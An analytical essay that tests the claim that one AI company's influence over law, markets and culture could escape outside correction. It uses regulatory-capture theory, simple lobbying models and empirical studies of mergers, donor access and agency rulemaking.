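# Whether one company's control of law, market and culture removes checks and balances in AI development

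## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Checks and balances let one part of a political system stop or correct another. For example, courts can strike down laws, and voters can remove governments. Some critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry argue that nothing comparable restrains the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The strongest version of the argument is that if one company can shape the law, the market and the culture around AI, nobody outside it can correct its decisions, and the technology comes to serve that company.

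The political scientist Allison Stanger gives an example in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, declined to release its most capable model to the public and offered it to some 50 vetted partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been the responsible course, but she objects that a private firm made such an important decision alone, without public deliberation and without having to answer to anyone.

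### Four forces that regulate behaviour

The claim rests on the idea that law is only one of several ways to control what people do. Lawrence Lessig, then a professor at Harvard Law School, gave a well-known account of this idea in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He described four forces that regulate behaviour:

- Law orders people to act in certain ways and threatens to punish them if they do not.
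- Norms also work by threat of punishment, but a community does the punishing, for example by shunning someone.
- Markets constrain people through price.
- Architecture is the physical or technical make-up of the world. A wall stops people from seeing into a room, and a website can refuse entry without a password. Lessig called the architecture of computer networks "code".

An actor who controls one force can use it to change the others. Lessig's example is a government that wants people to smoke less. It can ban smoking outright. It can also act through the market by taxing cigarettes, through norms by paying for advertisements against smoking, or through the product's architecture by limiting the nicotine in a cigarette.

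Lessig worried that indirect methods of this kind can hide who is responsible. Voters can repeal a rule they dislike only if they know who made it. He cited *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 US Supreme Court case about a Reagan administration rule that forbade doctors in government-funded family planning clinics to recommend or discuss abortion. Lessig argued that many patients would take the doctor's silence for medical judgement and would not realise that the government had required it.

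He saw a related problem with rules that private parties write into software. A court can examine a contract before enforcing it and soften excessive terms, but software enforces its terms automatically, and those terms serve the private interests of whoever wrote the code.

In Lessig's diagram, law, markets, norms and architecture all constrain a regulated party, such as a company. Unlike most companies, an AI developer writes much of the architecture its users live with, so the restraint has to come from law, markets and norms. The claim is that one company could come to direct those three forces as well, through legal influence, market power and cultural influence. Legal influence is the power to shape, delay, avoid or write the rules that bind the company. Market power is the power to set terms because customers, suppliers or rivals have no good alternative. Cultural influence is the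 power to shape what researchers, journalists, officials and the public take to be normal, true or desirable.

Cohen (2021), in *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, calls Lessig's scheme a "simple, flat taxonomy" that treats the forces as different in kind and origin and so misses how they interact. This is a little harsh, since Lessig did describe the forces acting on one another. Cohen also points out that companies don't only respond to legal institutions but work to rebuild them to suit their own activities. Lessig had hoped that markets and norms would moderate the power of code, but Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, argues that markets amplified it while norms did little. Amazon, for instance, blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools from its site. Boulos works for a company that builds AI agents, and such companies would gain from the access rights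 he proposes.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) presents a more recent scheme that starts from actors instead of forces. It counts people, the state, enterprises and certain AI systems as four actors, and traces economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power among them. Treating AI systems as actors in their own right is useful for some questions but less so for this one, which concerns the company that decides how a system behaves.

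### What counts as a check

A check is a person or institution outside a decision that can find out about it and stop, change or punish it. Once they know about a decision, customers and suppliers can refuse the company's terms or leave, and regulators, courts and legislatures can impose sanctions.

Two parts of this definition, finding out and sanction, come from the study of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* follows the same sequence and notes that the consequences can be positive as well as negative. The definition used here adds the ability to leave, which matters for companies because people can,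 in principle, stop dealing with them.

An institution can look like a check on a company without having what it needs to act as one. Facebook set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review content decisions and eventually gave it more than $200 million. In January 2025, Stanger reports, Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. In her view, this happened because a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review.

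Two companies can compete hard for new customers while their existing customers find it difficult to leave. von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, expects this to happen with personal AI agents, which buy things, send emails and make reservations for a user. People can switch between chatbots fairly easily, but an agent that knows a person's preferences and works through their bank, calendar and email accounts is much harder to give up. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, similarly concludes that concentrated power is most problematic when people cannot understand a decision, negotiate its conditions, change provider or obtain a review. The existence of a competing product does not by itself enable them to do any of these things.

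Competition also restrains a company only when its customers notice and dislike its conduct. A job applicant rejected by an employer's AI system is not the developer's customer and cannot switch to a competitor. If the employer is satisfied with the system, a rival developer may copy it. Still, competition can restrain conduct that buyers care about. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the example of Apple, whose customers often prefer more control over their data. That preference gives companies a commercial reason to provide it.

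Good intentions do not count as a check. *Digital Domination* applies the republican theory of liberty, in which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if no interference ever happens. A company with excellent motives and no outside constraint would fail this test, because people would depend on its motives staying the same, whether or not it ever harmed them.

### The five links

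The claim is a chain of five statements:

1. Market power buys legal influence.
2. Market power buys cultural influence.
3. The three levers strengthen one another.
4. Correction from outside weakens.
5. The technology then serves its owner.

The claim holds only if all five links in the chain hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. The whole chain would then hold with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Strong evidence for one link does not establish the others, so each needs its own test.

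The link from market power to legal influence would be doubtful if large companies regularly failed to block rules they had fought hard against, if small firms did just as well by organising, or if companies that gained from a rule had done nothing to obtain it.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's systemic environmental risks, draws on earlier literature to argue that market concentration gives a few firms disproportionate influence over the ethical, policy, cultural and educational frameworks that govern AI. Agreement between companies and officials is weak evidence for this, because the officials may already have held the same views. A better test compares people's views before and after contact with a company's money or arguments, or compares researchers the company funds with similar researchers it doesn't. The link between market concentration and cultural influence looks doubtful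 if funded and unfunded researchers reach the same conclusions, or if the public grows more hostile as companies spend more.

The idea that the levers strengthen one another has a source in economics. Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm which dominates its market has the means and good reason to seek political power, and that economic and political concentration then feed each other. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, summarises this as a self-reinforcing loop. One company holding all three levers would not prove the loop, because one very successful product might have produced them all. Evidence for the loop would need to show that a gain in one lever came before, and helped to cause, a gain in another. A gain in one lever can also weaken another, since size can attract antitrust cases and heavy lobbying can reduce public trust in a company. If such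 reactions usually outweigh the gains, concentrated power limits itself.

We can test whether outside correction weakens by looking at particular cases. The most useful are those in which an outsider made a company do something it had tried to avoid. Voluntary changes are weaker evidence, since the company may have wanted to change anyway. A lack of corrections is hard to interpret. It could mean that outsiders were powerless, that there was little to correct, or that the company behaved well because it expected a response.

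People most often assume the last link without arguing for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. An argument for either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It is reasonable to expect the same of arguments about smaller harms. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* accepts that concentrated power can support innovation and make advanced capabilities widely available, and that large companies do not inevitably violate rights. The link should therefore be tested in cases where the company's interest and the public's interest diverge. If a company controlled law, market and culture and still gave way to the public in such cases, the link would fail.

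### The standard of proof for capture

Legal influence is the subject of a large literature on regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as a regulated industry's successful effort to turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They proposed this definition because they thought scholars and commentators diagnosed capture far too easily, and they ask for three things before anyone claims to have found it.

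The first is an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be proved wrong. The second is a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's. The third is intentional action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Neither motive nor benefit to the industry is enough.

Suppose a legislature orders independent audits of AI systems, and the responsible agency later exempts the kind of system that one developer sells. To show that the developer had captured the agency, a critic would have to argue that the audits served the public, show that the exemption weakened them, and produce evidence that the developer sought the exemption and that its efforts influenced the decision. If the agency granted the exemption only because it had too few auditors, the developer would have benefited without capturing the agency.

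Carpenter and Moss show how often people skip the last step. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would come to take the railroads' view. The letter is evidence only that one interested observer expected capture, though writers have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate US airlines, is probably the closest American case to their standard, but even there Carpenter and Moss find the evidence that industry caused the shift incomplete.

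They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Strong capture does so much damage that the public would be better off if the rules were abolished or entirely replaced. Older theories, above all George Stigler's, treated strong capture as nearly inevitable. In the conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter write that this view is "increasingly difficult to reconcile with the world as it is."

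Two further kinds of capture matter for AI. Corrosive capture weakens or removes rules that the public interest calls for. It can work through preemption, in which a federal rule displaces state laws on the same matter. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators used preemption to exempt the institutions they supervised from state mortgage laws. Cultural capture occurs when officials come to share an industry's outlook without being paid or pressured to. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to it as to any other kind of capture, which is that the change in outlook must harm the public and companies must have intended it.

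The scholars who proposed the standard concede that it may miss real cases. Intent is hard to document, and the public interest is harder to define. In ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, Carpenter suggested judging the public interest in practice by the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This test works well when an agency departs from its instructions, but badly when there is no statute yet or when the industry helped write the statute, and both situations can arise with a new technology. A company can also hold legal influence without capturing anything, by keeping a legislature from acting.

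### One company, a few companies or one person

Stanger complains about "a small number of private firms". Some writers discuss a single leader, and others discuss the people who run the companies. These are different claims, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

A single company would need a lead that its rivals could not close. Cotra (2026) takes that possibility seriously in *Could a company overpower nations?*, but observed in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other in capability. She worries about what might happen if AI begins to speed up its own development.

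A few companies could produce much the same result by wanting the same rules. Companies that compete in the market are often allies on legislation. Carpenter and Moss suggest that firms can agree fairly easily on deregulation, which lowers costs for all of them, but find it harder to agree on barriers to entry, which help some firms and hurt others. The number of AI companies is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent political voices. A better test is whether the companies have opposed each other over a rule, and whether their disagreement changed the outcome.

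Control by one person also raises the question of whether anyone inside the company can overrule its head. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in an interview that individual companies should not be able to control how AI develops. He was particularly concerned about Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, according to JawaPos' *Bill Gates Desak Pemerintah AS Kendalikan Kekuatan Bos Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). An opinion article, the Los Angeles Times' *The Jensen Huang affair is a warning against market concentration* (2026), adds Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and argues that these five effectively control the development of frontier AI. It responds to the resignation of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, after press reports about his private conduct. Nvidia lost more than $1.3 trillion in market value,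 which the article treats as a sign of how much had come to depend on one man. But the episode is also weak evidence against the idea that such men answer to nobody, since reporters found out about his conduct, investors sold their shares, and he left the job within days of his public admission.

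## What economic and political theory predicts

The idea that market power leads to influence over the law has a long history in economics. But most of the theory is about whole industries and may not apply to one large company. There are also good theoretical reasons to expect that concentration sometimes gives companies less reason to lobby, or gives their opponents more reason to lobby against them.

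### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He wrote that an industry can ask the state for money, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. An industry will often prefer limits on competitors to money, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. By Stigler's account, US quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

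Stigler thought voters would have rejected the quotas in a direct and informed vote. To explain why such rules survive, he drew on Mancur Olson's work on collective action. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) restates Olson's argument that the smaller a group is, the more each member has at stake, and so the more reason each has to act. The quotas cost roughly 200 million Americans $5 billion a year. That was about $25 each, hardly worth the trouble of finding out how the quotas worked, but an oil refiner had every reason to find out. Elections do little to correct this, because a voter chooses a representative on many issues at once, while an industry can reward or punish that representative over one.

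The same problem arises inside an industry. If a rule helps every company, each would like the others to pay for the lobbying, which economists call free-riding. Stigler suggested that a more concentrated industry could therefore invest more in a campaign for legislation. He presented this only as a plausible conjecture, since economists then had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. Later models support the reasoning behind it. In *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023), for instance, groups with similar interests free-ride on one another, and some stay out of politics altogether.

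Stigler's evidence is stronger for influence by industries than for influence by large companies. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railway. These limits clearly favoured the railways. His statistics on occupational licensing were much weaker, and he acknowledged that over half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. Oil import quotas favoured small companies: the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler thought small firms generally had more influence under regulation than they would have in an unregulated market.

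Some rules favour large companies even though nobody designed them to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the economist Sam Peltzman's examples of drug trials and the 2010 banking reforms. These rules may make drugs and banks safer, but large, established firms can bear the cost of complying much more easily than small ones. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this advantage would not be enough to show capture.

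### A worked example

To see how much free-riding can matter, suppose a rule is worth 100 to an industry, and total lobbying of L wins it with probability L/(L + 10). Each additional unit of lobbying then helps less than the one before.

A single company that receives the whole benefit chooses L to maximise its expected gain minus its spending:

100 × L/(L + 10) − L

The company keeps spending until one more unit of lobbying adds one unit of expected gain. This happens when 1,000/(L + 10)² = 1, so L + 10 is the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6. The company therefore spends about 21.6 and wins with probability 21.6/31.6, or about 0.68.

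Suppose instead that four equal companies share the benefit. Each would gain 25, and each decides how much to spend while taking the others' spending as given. The condition becomes 250/(L + 10)² = 1, which gives total spending of about 5.8 and a probability of 0.37. With ten companies, each would gain only 10. The first unit of lobbying raises the probability by about 0.1, so it is worth about 1 to the company that pays for it. That is no more than it costs, so no company spends anything.

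| Companies sharing the benefit | Gain to each | Total lobbying | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 21.6 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 50 | 12.4 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 25 | 5.8 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

These results depend on several assumptions. The companies care only about expected profit, they know how lobbying affects their chances, and nobody lobbies against them. The rule is worth 100 in total however many companies there are, and each company gets its full share of the benefit whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying.

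The number of companies matters less if they differ in size. Suppose one large company would receive 70 of the 100 and many small ones would share the rest. The large company spends about 16.5 and has a 62% chance of winning, while the small ones spend nothing. An industry with one large company and twenty small ones can therefore lobby almost as hard as a monopoly.

Companies can also overcome free-riding without merging. If the four equal companies join a trade association that can make them all pay, they will together spend 21.6, the same as the single company. Each then expects a net gain of 11.7, compared with 7.7 when they free-ride. In this example, concentration helps an industry only to the extent that its companies would otherwise fail to cooperate.

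### A regulator who needs the company's information

A company can have influence without paying for a campaign if officials depend on it for information. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency regulates a company and Congress oversees the agency. The company knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency sometimes finds out, but Congress learns this only if the agency reports it. The agency can claim to have found nothing, but it can't fake evidence.

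In a simplified version with made-up numbers, a job costs a company either 60 or 100. If Congress doesn't know which, it has to offer 100 to be sure the job gets done, and a low-cost company keeps 40. That company will want the agency to stay silent about its costs. It might offer an official a future job, or refrain from criticising the agency in public. Such favours are inefficient, so suppose the company has to spend 2 to give an official something worth 1. It could then offer a benefit worth up to 20, and Congress would need to reward the agency with at least 20 for reporting the truth.

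Congress can also make the agency's silence less valuable to the company by reducing the 40 in hidden profit that silence protects. In the full model, Congress does this with a contract that rewards the company less for cutting costs, which also gives the company less reason to be efficient. The threat of capture therefore makes regulation worse even if the agency always tells the truth.

AI regulators may depend even more heavily on companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks for which only a frontier model's developer could take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security vulnerabilities and monitoring how people use the model. Regulators assessing how well a developer has done these tasks may have to begin with its own account. But the list also includes giving the government models to test before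 release, which would let officials learn some things for themselves.

Laffont and Tirole's model has only one company, or an industry that acts as one, so it doesn't directly compare concentrated and competitive markets. Competition would probably help a regulator, though, because a rival that already uses a safety measure can disprove a developer's claim that the measure is impossible.

### How money and political power could feed each other

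Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, explains where a dominant company gets the means and motives to influence politics. Its means include the ability to make credible promises. An official may hope to work for a company later, but only if the company is likely to survive. Zingales writes that at the height of the 2008 financial crisis, job offers from Citigroup were not very credible, whereas JPMorgan Chase looked reliable. A dominant company also faces fewer opponents in its own sector.

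A company seeks political power because it fears the government will take away what it has. The government can do this more easily if the company owes its position to luck or to having been first, rather than to a real technological lead, because the economy then loses little if someone else takes over. Zingales calls the resulting loop between money and political power the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

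*Corporations and Regulators* (Albino, Hu and Bar-Yam, 2013) adds a reason why size might matter. In its model, a company and an official can both profit from a deal whenever the decision is worth more to the company than it costs the official in risk and lost reputation. Suppose a decision is worth $1 billion to the company and would cost the official $5 million. For a ten-point increase in the chance of a favourable decision, the company would pay up to $100 million and the official would accept anything above $500,000. As companies grow, the amount they would pay rises, but the amount the official would accept stays the same. Taken literally, though, the model predicts capture almost everywhere that large sums are at stake. It includes the public only through the official's costs, so no rival group can lobby against the company.

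A feedback loop can also level off. Suppose a company gains 10 units of market power, and each round of political influence returns half of the previous gain. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which approaches 20. It would grow without limit only if each round returned at least as much as the last. Zingales doesn't claim to know what fraction each round returns, but he names several things that could reduce it, including independent courts, a free press and limits on campaign money. New technology can break the loop too. Blockbuster's network of video shops was a huge barrier to competitors until people could rent films over the internet.

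### Pressure from the other side

Stigler's theory is mostly about the winners. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1983 that the losers also lobby, and lobby harder the more wasteful a policy is. A tax-funded subsidy usually costs taxpayers more than the recipients gain, because taxes discourage useful activity. As this waste grows, taxpayers have more to gain by fighting the subsidy and its supporters have less to win. On this view, competition between groups tends to eliminate the worst policies, even if no politician cares about the public interest.

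Suppose the worked example also includes an organised group that would lose D if the rule passed and spends M opposing it. The rule then passes with probability L/(L + M + 10), and both sides choose their spending as before. If D is 100, the supporters spend 25 and the opponents 15, and the rule passes with probability 0.5. If D is 200, the opponents spend 34.4 and the probability falls to a third. More damaging rules are less likely to pass, as Becker predicted.

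The result changes if the losers can't organise. Suppose the same loss of 200 falls on 1,000 people who act separately, so that each loses 0.2. If the industry spends 21.6, a person would have to lose more than 46 before it was worth spending anything to oppose the rule. Nobody loses that much, so nobody opposes it, and the probability returns to 0.68. The disagreement between Becker and Olson therefore depends largely on how easily the losers can act together.

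In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando studied lobbying over additions to the US endangered species list. She found that groups responded to the costs and benefits at stake, but found no support for Becker's idea that they also adjust their pressure in response to pressure from the other side. The study covers one policy area with limited data, so it doesn't refute Becker, but it suggests that opposition may not grow automatically.

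Laffont and Tirole raise a different objection, that opposing groups can together make regulation worse. In one version of their model, a company pollutes and local environmentalists want it to produce less. The company profits if its costs are low and Congress doesn't know this, while the environmentalists benefit if its costs are high and Congress doesn't know, because Congress then orders less output. Both therefore have reasons to want the agency to hide information, and their pressures add up instead of cancelling out. Laffont and Tirole note that this shared interest depends heavily on assuming that Congress can't shut the company down.

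In *American Capitalism* (1952), John Kenneth Galbraith gave another reason to expect resistance. He argued that power on one side of a market encourages people on the other side to organise until they are strong enough to resist, which he called countervailing power. Large manufacturers, for example, had to bargain with large retail chains, and steel companies with unions. Concentration would then create some of its own opposition. It would also solve part of Olson's problem, since a few large customers can organise more easily than millions of small ones. But Galbraith thought weaker groups such as farm workers often needed the government's help to organise, and that help may not come if a company already influences the government. A powerful customer may also use its strength to get itself a better price and not care how the company treats everyone else.

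A company without rivals also has less use for rules that exclude them. If nobody could catch up with its technology anyway, a barrier to entry might be worth only 10 to it instead of 100, and in the worked example it would then spend nothing to obtain one. This is perhaps the best theoretical reason to think complete dominance could reduce lobbying.

However, few companies can be certain that no rival will appear, and even a secure monopolist has to fear government action. ProMarket summarises Zingales's argument that governments can easily justify action against a monopoly as a correction to the market, so the companies with the most market power have the most reason to seek control over government. If avoiding a break-up is worth 100 to the monopolist, and lobbying works as it did before, it will again spend 21.6, but to prevent government action instead of to keep out competitors.

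### When companies want opposite rules

Companies in the same industry often want opposite rules, unlike in the examples so far. Suppose a law would make a large AI developer let its customers move their data to a smaller rival, and this would cost the developer 100 and gain the rival 100. This is the earlier case in which D is 100. The rival spends 25 supporting the law, the large developer spends 15 opposing it, and it passes with probability 0.5.

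If the two companies merge, one half of the new company would gain from the law exactly what the other half would lose, so the company has no reason to spend anything on lobbying. Total lobbying falls from 40 to 0, and the chance that the law passes also falls to 0 because nobody is lobbying for it. Lobbying falls by the same amount whether the law is good or bad for the public, so the merger harms the public if the law would have made it easier for people to leave, but benefits the public if the law would have given the smaller company an exclusive licence that harmed consumers.

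Most companies lobby both for rules that would also benefit their rivals and for rules that would benefit them at a rival's expense. For example, two equal companies might share the benefit of one rule worth 100 and disagree about another that would move 100 from one to the other. Before a merger, together they spend 12.4 on the shared rule and 40 on the disputed one. Afterwards, the merged company spends 21.6 on the shared rule and nothing on the other. Total lobbying falls from 52.4 to 21.6, but the chance of winning the shared rule rises from 0.55 to 0.68. *Political Power and Market Power*, by Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, uses a more detailed model and likewise concludes that concentration can raise or lower total lobbying, depending on the policy.

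A merger can also reduce what officials know. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) describes models in which interest groups alert legislators when an agency departs from its instructions. A company harmed by a rule has a reason to tell legislators about the rule's flaws, and it usually understands the technology better than they do. If a rival buys that company, legislators no longer get this informed criticism.

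### What only measurement can settle

In theory, concentration can increase or reduce a company's influence over the rules, depending on how often companies want the same thing, how well they cooperate without merging, and how well their opponents can organise. These factors vary between industries and between rules.

The size of the effect is just as uncertain. The worked example sets the difficulty of influencing the decision at 10, a number chosen only for illustration. Concentration makes a very large difference at that value. The difference would be moderate at 1, where a monopoly would win with probability 0.90 and ten companies that free-ride on one another would win with probability 0.68. At 100, concentration would make no difference, because even a monopoly would spend nothing.

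Lobbying alone is not an adequate measure of influence, because an industry can have the most influence when it doesn't lobby. In Groll and O'Halloran's model, an agency wants strict rules, an industry wants none, and the agency is harmed whenever the industry lobbies against a proposal. Suppose the agency's preferred strictness is 10. With one set of values, it proposes 12 because it expects lobbying, which then brings the final rule down to 6. If lobbying would harm the agency enough, the agency instead proposes 0 at the start, and the industry gets everything it wants without lobbying.

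Real lobbying budgets are hard to interpret for the same reason. Zingales reports that Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, when its revenue was $80 billion. Google may have spent only 0.02% of its revenue because it had little interest in politics, because it faced weak opposition, or because officials already took its wishes into account. To tell these apart, researchers need to look at which rules governments adopt and enforce, as well as what companies spend. They also need to compare companies before and after a change in size, since a company may have grown large because it was good at politics.

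## Statistical studies of company size and political influence

To measure the link between market power and legal influence, researchers need to know whether companies spend more on politics as their markets become more concentrated, whether the money gets them access to officials, and whether access changes policy. Different researchers have studied each question, mostly with US data and across many industries, so their results apply only loosely to a single dominant company.

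### Mergers and lobbying

Mergers are a good test of the first question because they increase concentration on a known date. Cowgill and colleagues combined records of US mergers, federal lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017 for over 15,000 companies, most of them publicly traded.

A merged company is larger than either of its parts, so comparing it with one of them would be misleading. Cowgill and colleagues avoid this by adding together the spending of companies that later merge, even before the merger. If one company spends $100,000 on lobbying and the other $50,000, the merged company's spending counts as an increase only if it exceeds $150,000. They also adjust for total revenue.

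The first method, a panel event study, compares changes in spending at merging companies with changes at companies that aren't merging at the time. The weakness is that companies choose when to merge. For example, a surge of cheap imports could push two manufacturers to merge and also to lobby for tariffs.

The second method, a differential exposure design, focuses on mergers that had less to do with the companies' own circumstances. Mergers tend to come in waves, which are larger in some industries than in others. Suppose a company earned 80% of its initial revenue in an industry that has since had 50 mergers, and 20% in one that has had 10. Its exposure is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42. Companies with more exposure are more likely to merge, so the researchers use exposure to predict mergers and then check whether lobbying rises with the predicted mergers.

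Both methods show more lobbying after a merger:

| Change after an average merger | Event study | Exposure design |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying per year | About $140,000 more | About $300,000 more |
| Campaign contributions per year | About $8,000 more | About $20,000 more |
| Chance of having started an in-house lobbying team | 1.5 percentage points higher | About 7 points higher |
| Chance of having started a political action committee | 1.6 to 1.7 points higher | About 4.5 points higher |

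The increase in lobbying spending is roughly 15% to 35% of the merging companies' average. The result for campaign contributions through political action committees (PACs) is weaker. It loses statistical significance in the event study once the researchers add further controls, and it is only marginally significant in the exposure design.

Lobbying spending increases more after a merger when the companies are large. Among companies with above-median revenue, it rose by about $132,000 a year per merger, compared with a statistically insignificant $32,000 among the rest. The increase is also larger when the merging companies come from the same industry, which fits the theory that companies lobby more when they share the benefits with fewer rivals. Trade associations also spent more on lobbying after mergers in their industries.

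Cowgill and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first was that companies lobby to get the merger approved, but they found little sign of extra lobbying in the six months beforehand. The second was that a merger attracts political attacks that the company then has to fend off. They found no general increase after mergers in the share of companies' investor calls that dealt with political risk. This is only indirect evidence, since executives decide what to discuss on these calls and only about a third of the sample holds them regularly.

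A more serious problem is that changes in regulation can both set off merger waves and give companies a reason to lobby, and the exposure design can't fully separate these effects. The event study gives similar results when the researchers compare companies only with others in the same industry and half-year. This makes regulatory change a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out causes specific to one company.

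The researchers describe their results as "far from conclusive". They don't know which policies the additional lobbying was about, whether it succeeded, or whether it harmed the public, since companies also lobby for safety standards that may help consumers. The working paper had also not been peer reviewed. In a summary of an earlier version, the researchers suggested that competition authorities could consider lobbying power when reviewing mergers. That would make most sense if lobbying changes policy, which their study doesn't test.

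Cowgill and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that compared industries and found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. This is compatible with mergers raising companies' lobbying, because the increase at one company may make little difference to its industry, especially if it is only $140,000 a year.

### What money does for access

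People who give money to politicians often agree with them already, and politicians like to meet people who agree with them. Donors would therefore get more meetings even if the money had no effect. Kalla and Broockman (2016) ran an experiment to avoid this problem in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the US House of Representatives to meet some of its supporters about a bill to ban a chemical. The members all belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. All of the supporters had donated to political campaigns, but CREDO described them as "local campaign donors" to only 64 of the offices, chosen at random, and as "local constituents" to the other 127.

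The donors mainly got to see more senior people. Of the offices that knew about the donations, 12.5% offered a meeting with the representative or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the others. If other senior staff are included, the figures are 18.8% and 5.5%. Donors got a meeting of any kind 48.4% of the time and constituents 43.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The percentages are based on small numbers. Eight offices in the donor group offered a meeting with the representative or chief of staff, compared with three in the other group. The experiment also involved only one campaign group and one party. Its main limitation for questions about company size is that the emails didn't mention how much anyone had given, or to whom. The experiment suggests that being a donor helps, but it can't show that a company giving ten times as much would get better access.

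Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, however, found no evidence that donors had greater access in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, a field experiment on how municipalities in five US states complied with freedom of information requests. Officials have a legal duty to answer such requests, whereas members of Congress can choose whom to meet, so money may matter more where officials have more discretion.

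Companies can also pay for access by hiring people who already have it. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines whether clients who hire former congressional staff as lobbyists are paying for expertise or for connections. When a senator leaves office, a former aide loses a connection to someone in power but still knows as much about health policy or taxation as before.

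The study covers lobbying firms from 1998 to 2008. When a senator left office, the revenue from clients served by his or her former staff fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop was almost immediate, and revenue was still about 20% lower three years later. Lobbyists with connections to powerful committees lost the most. Revenue fell by 36% for those whose senator sat on the Finance Committee, but those whose senator sat on neither the Finance nor the Appropriations Committee had no significant loss.

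Only 88 lobbyists in the sample lost a senator in this way. The average effect of losing a member of the House was not statistically significant. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also left out lobbyists who work directly for a company, because they couldn't measure what each one earned. This omission matters because the merger study found that merging companies were more likely to set up their own lobbying teams.

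The results show that clients will pay for connections, which gives richer companies an advantage in getting them. However, the study has no direct evidence that clients got the policies they wanted. They may have overpaid, or wanted early information about a bill they had no hope of changing.

### Who influences the details of rules

Federal agencies write many of the detailed rules that companies must follow. An agency usually publishes a proposal, invites public comments, and then issues a final rule. Researchers can compare the proposal, the comments and the final rule to see whose requests the agency accepted.

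Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with the changes agencies made to those rules. The study found that business comments had an important influence on the final rules and that comments from others did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. The study covers few rules, and a correlation between comments and changes doesn't prove that the comments caused the changes, because an agency may already have been planning a change that companies asked for.

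Companies may also have more influence because their comments are more useful. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes research by Wagner, Barnes and Peters on 90 US Environmental Protection Agency rules about toxic substances. Regulated companies submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings. Groups representing the people the rules would protect sent only a few general comments. The agency has to answer detailed objections because a court may otherwise overturn the rule. Companies can therefore shape a rule through technical knowledge, even if officials feel no loyalty to them and expect nothing in return.

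The same pattern appears at the White House, where the Office of Management and Budget reviews important rules before agencies issue them. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) analysed more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This study is much larger but has a similar weakness, because groups may choose to lobby on rules they think the White House is willing to change.

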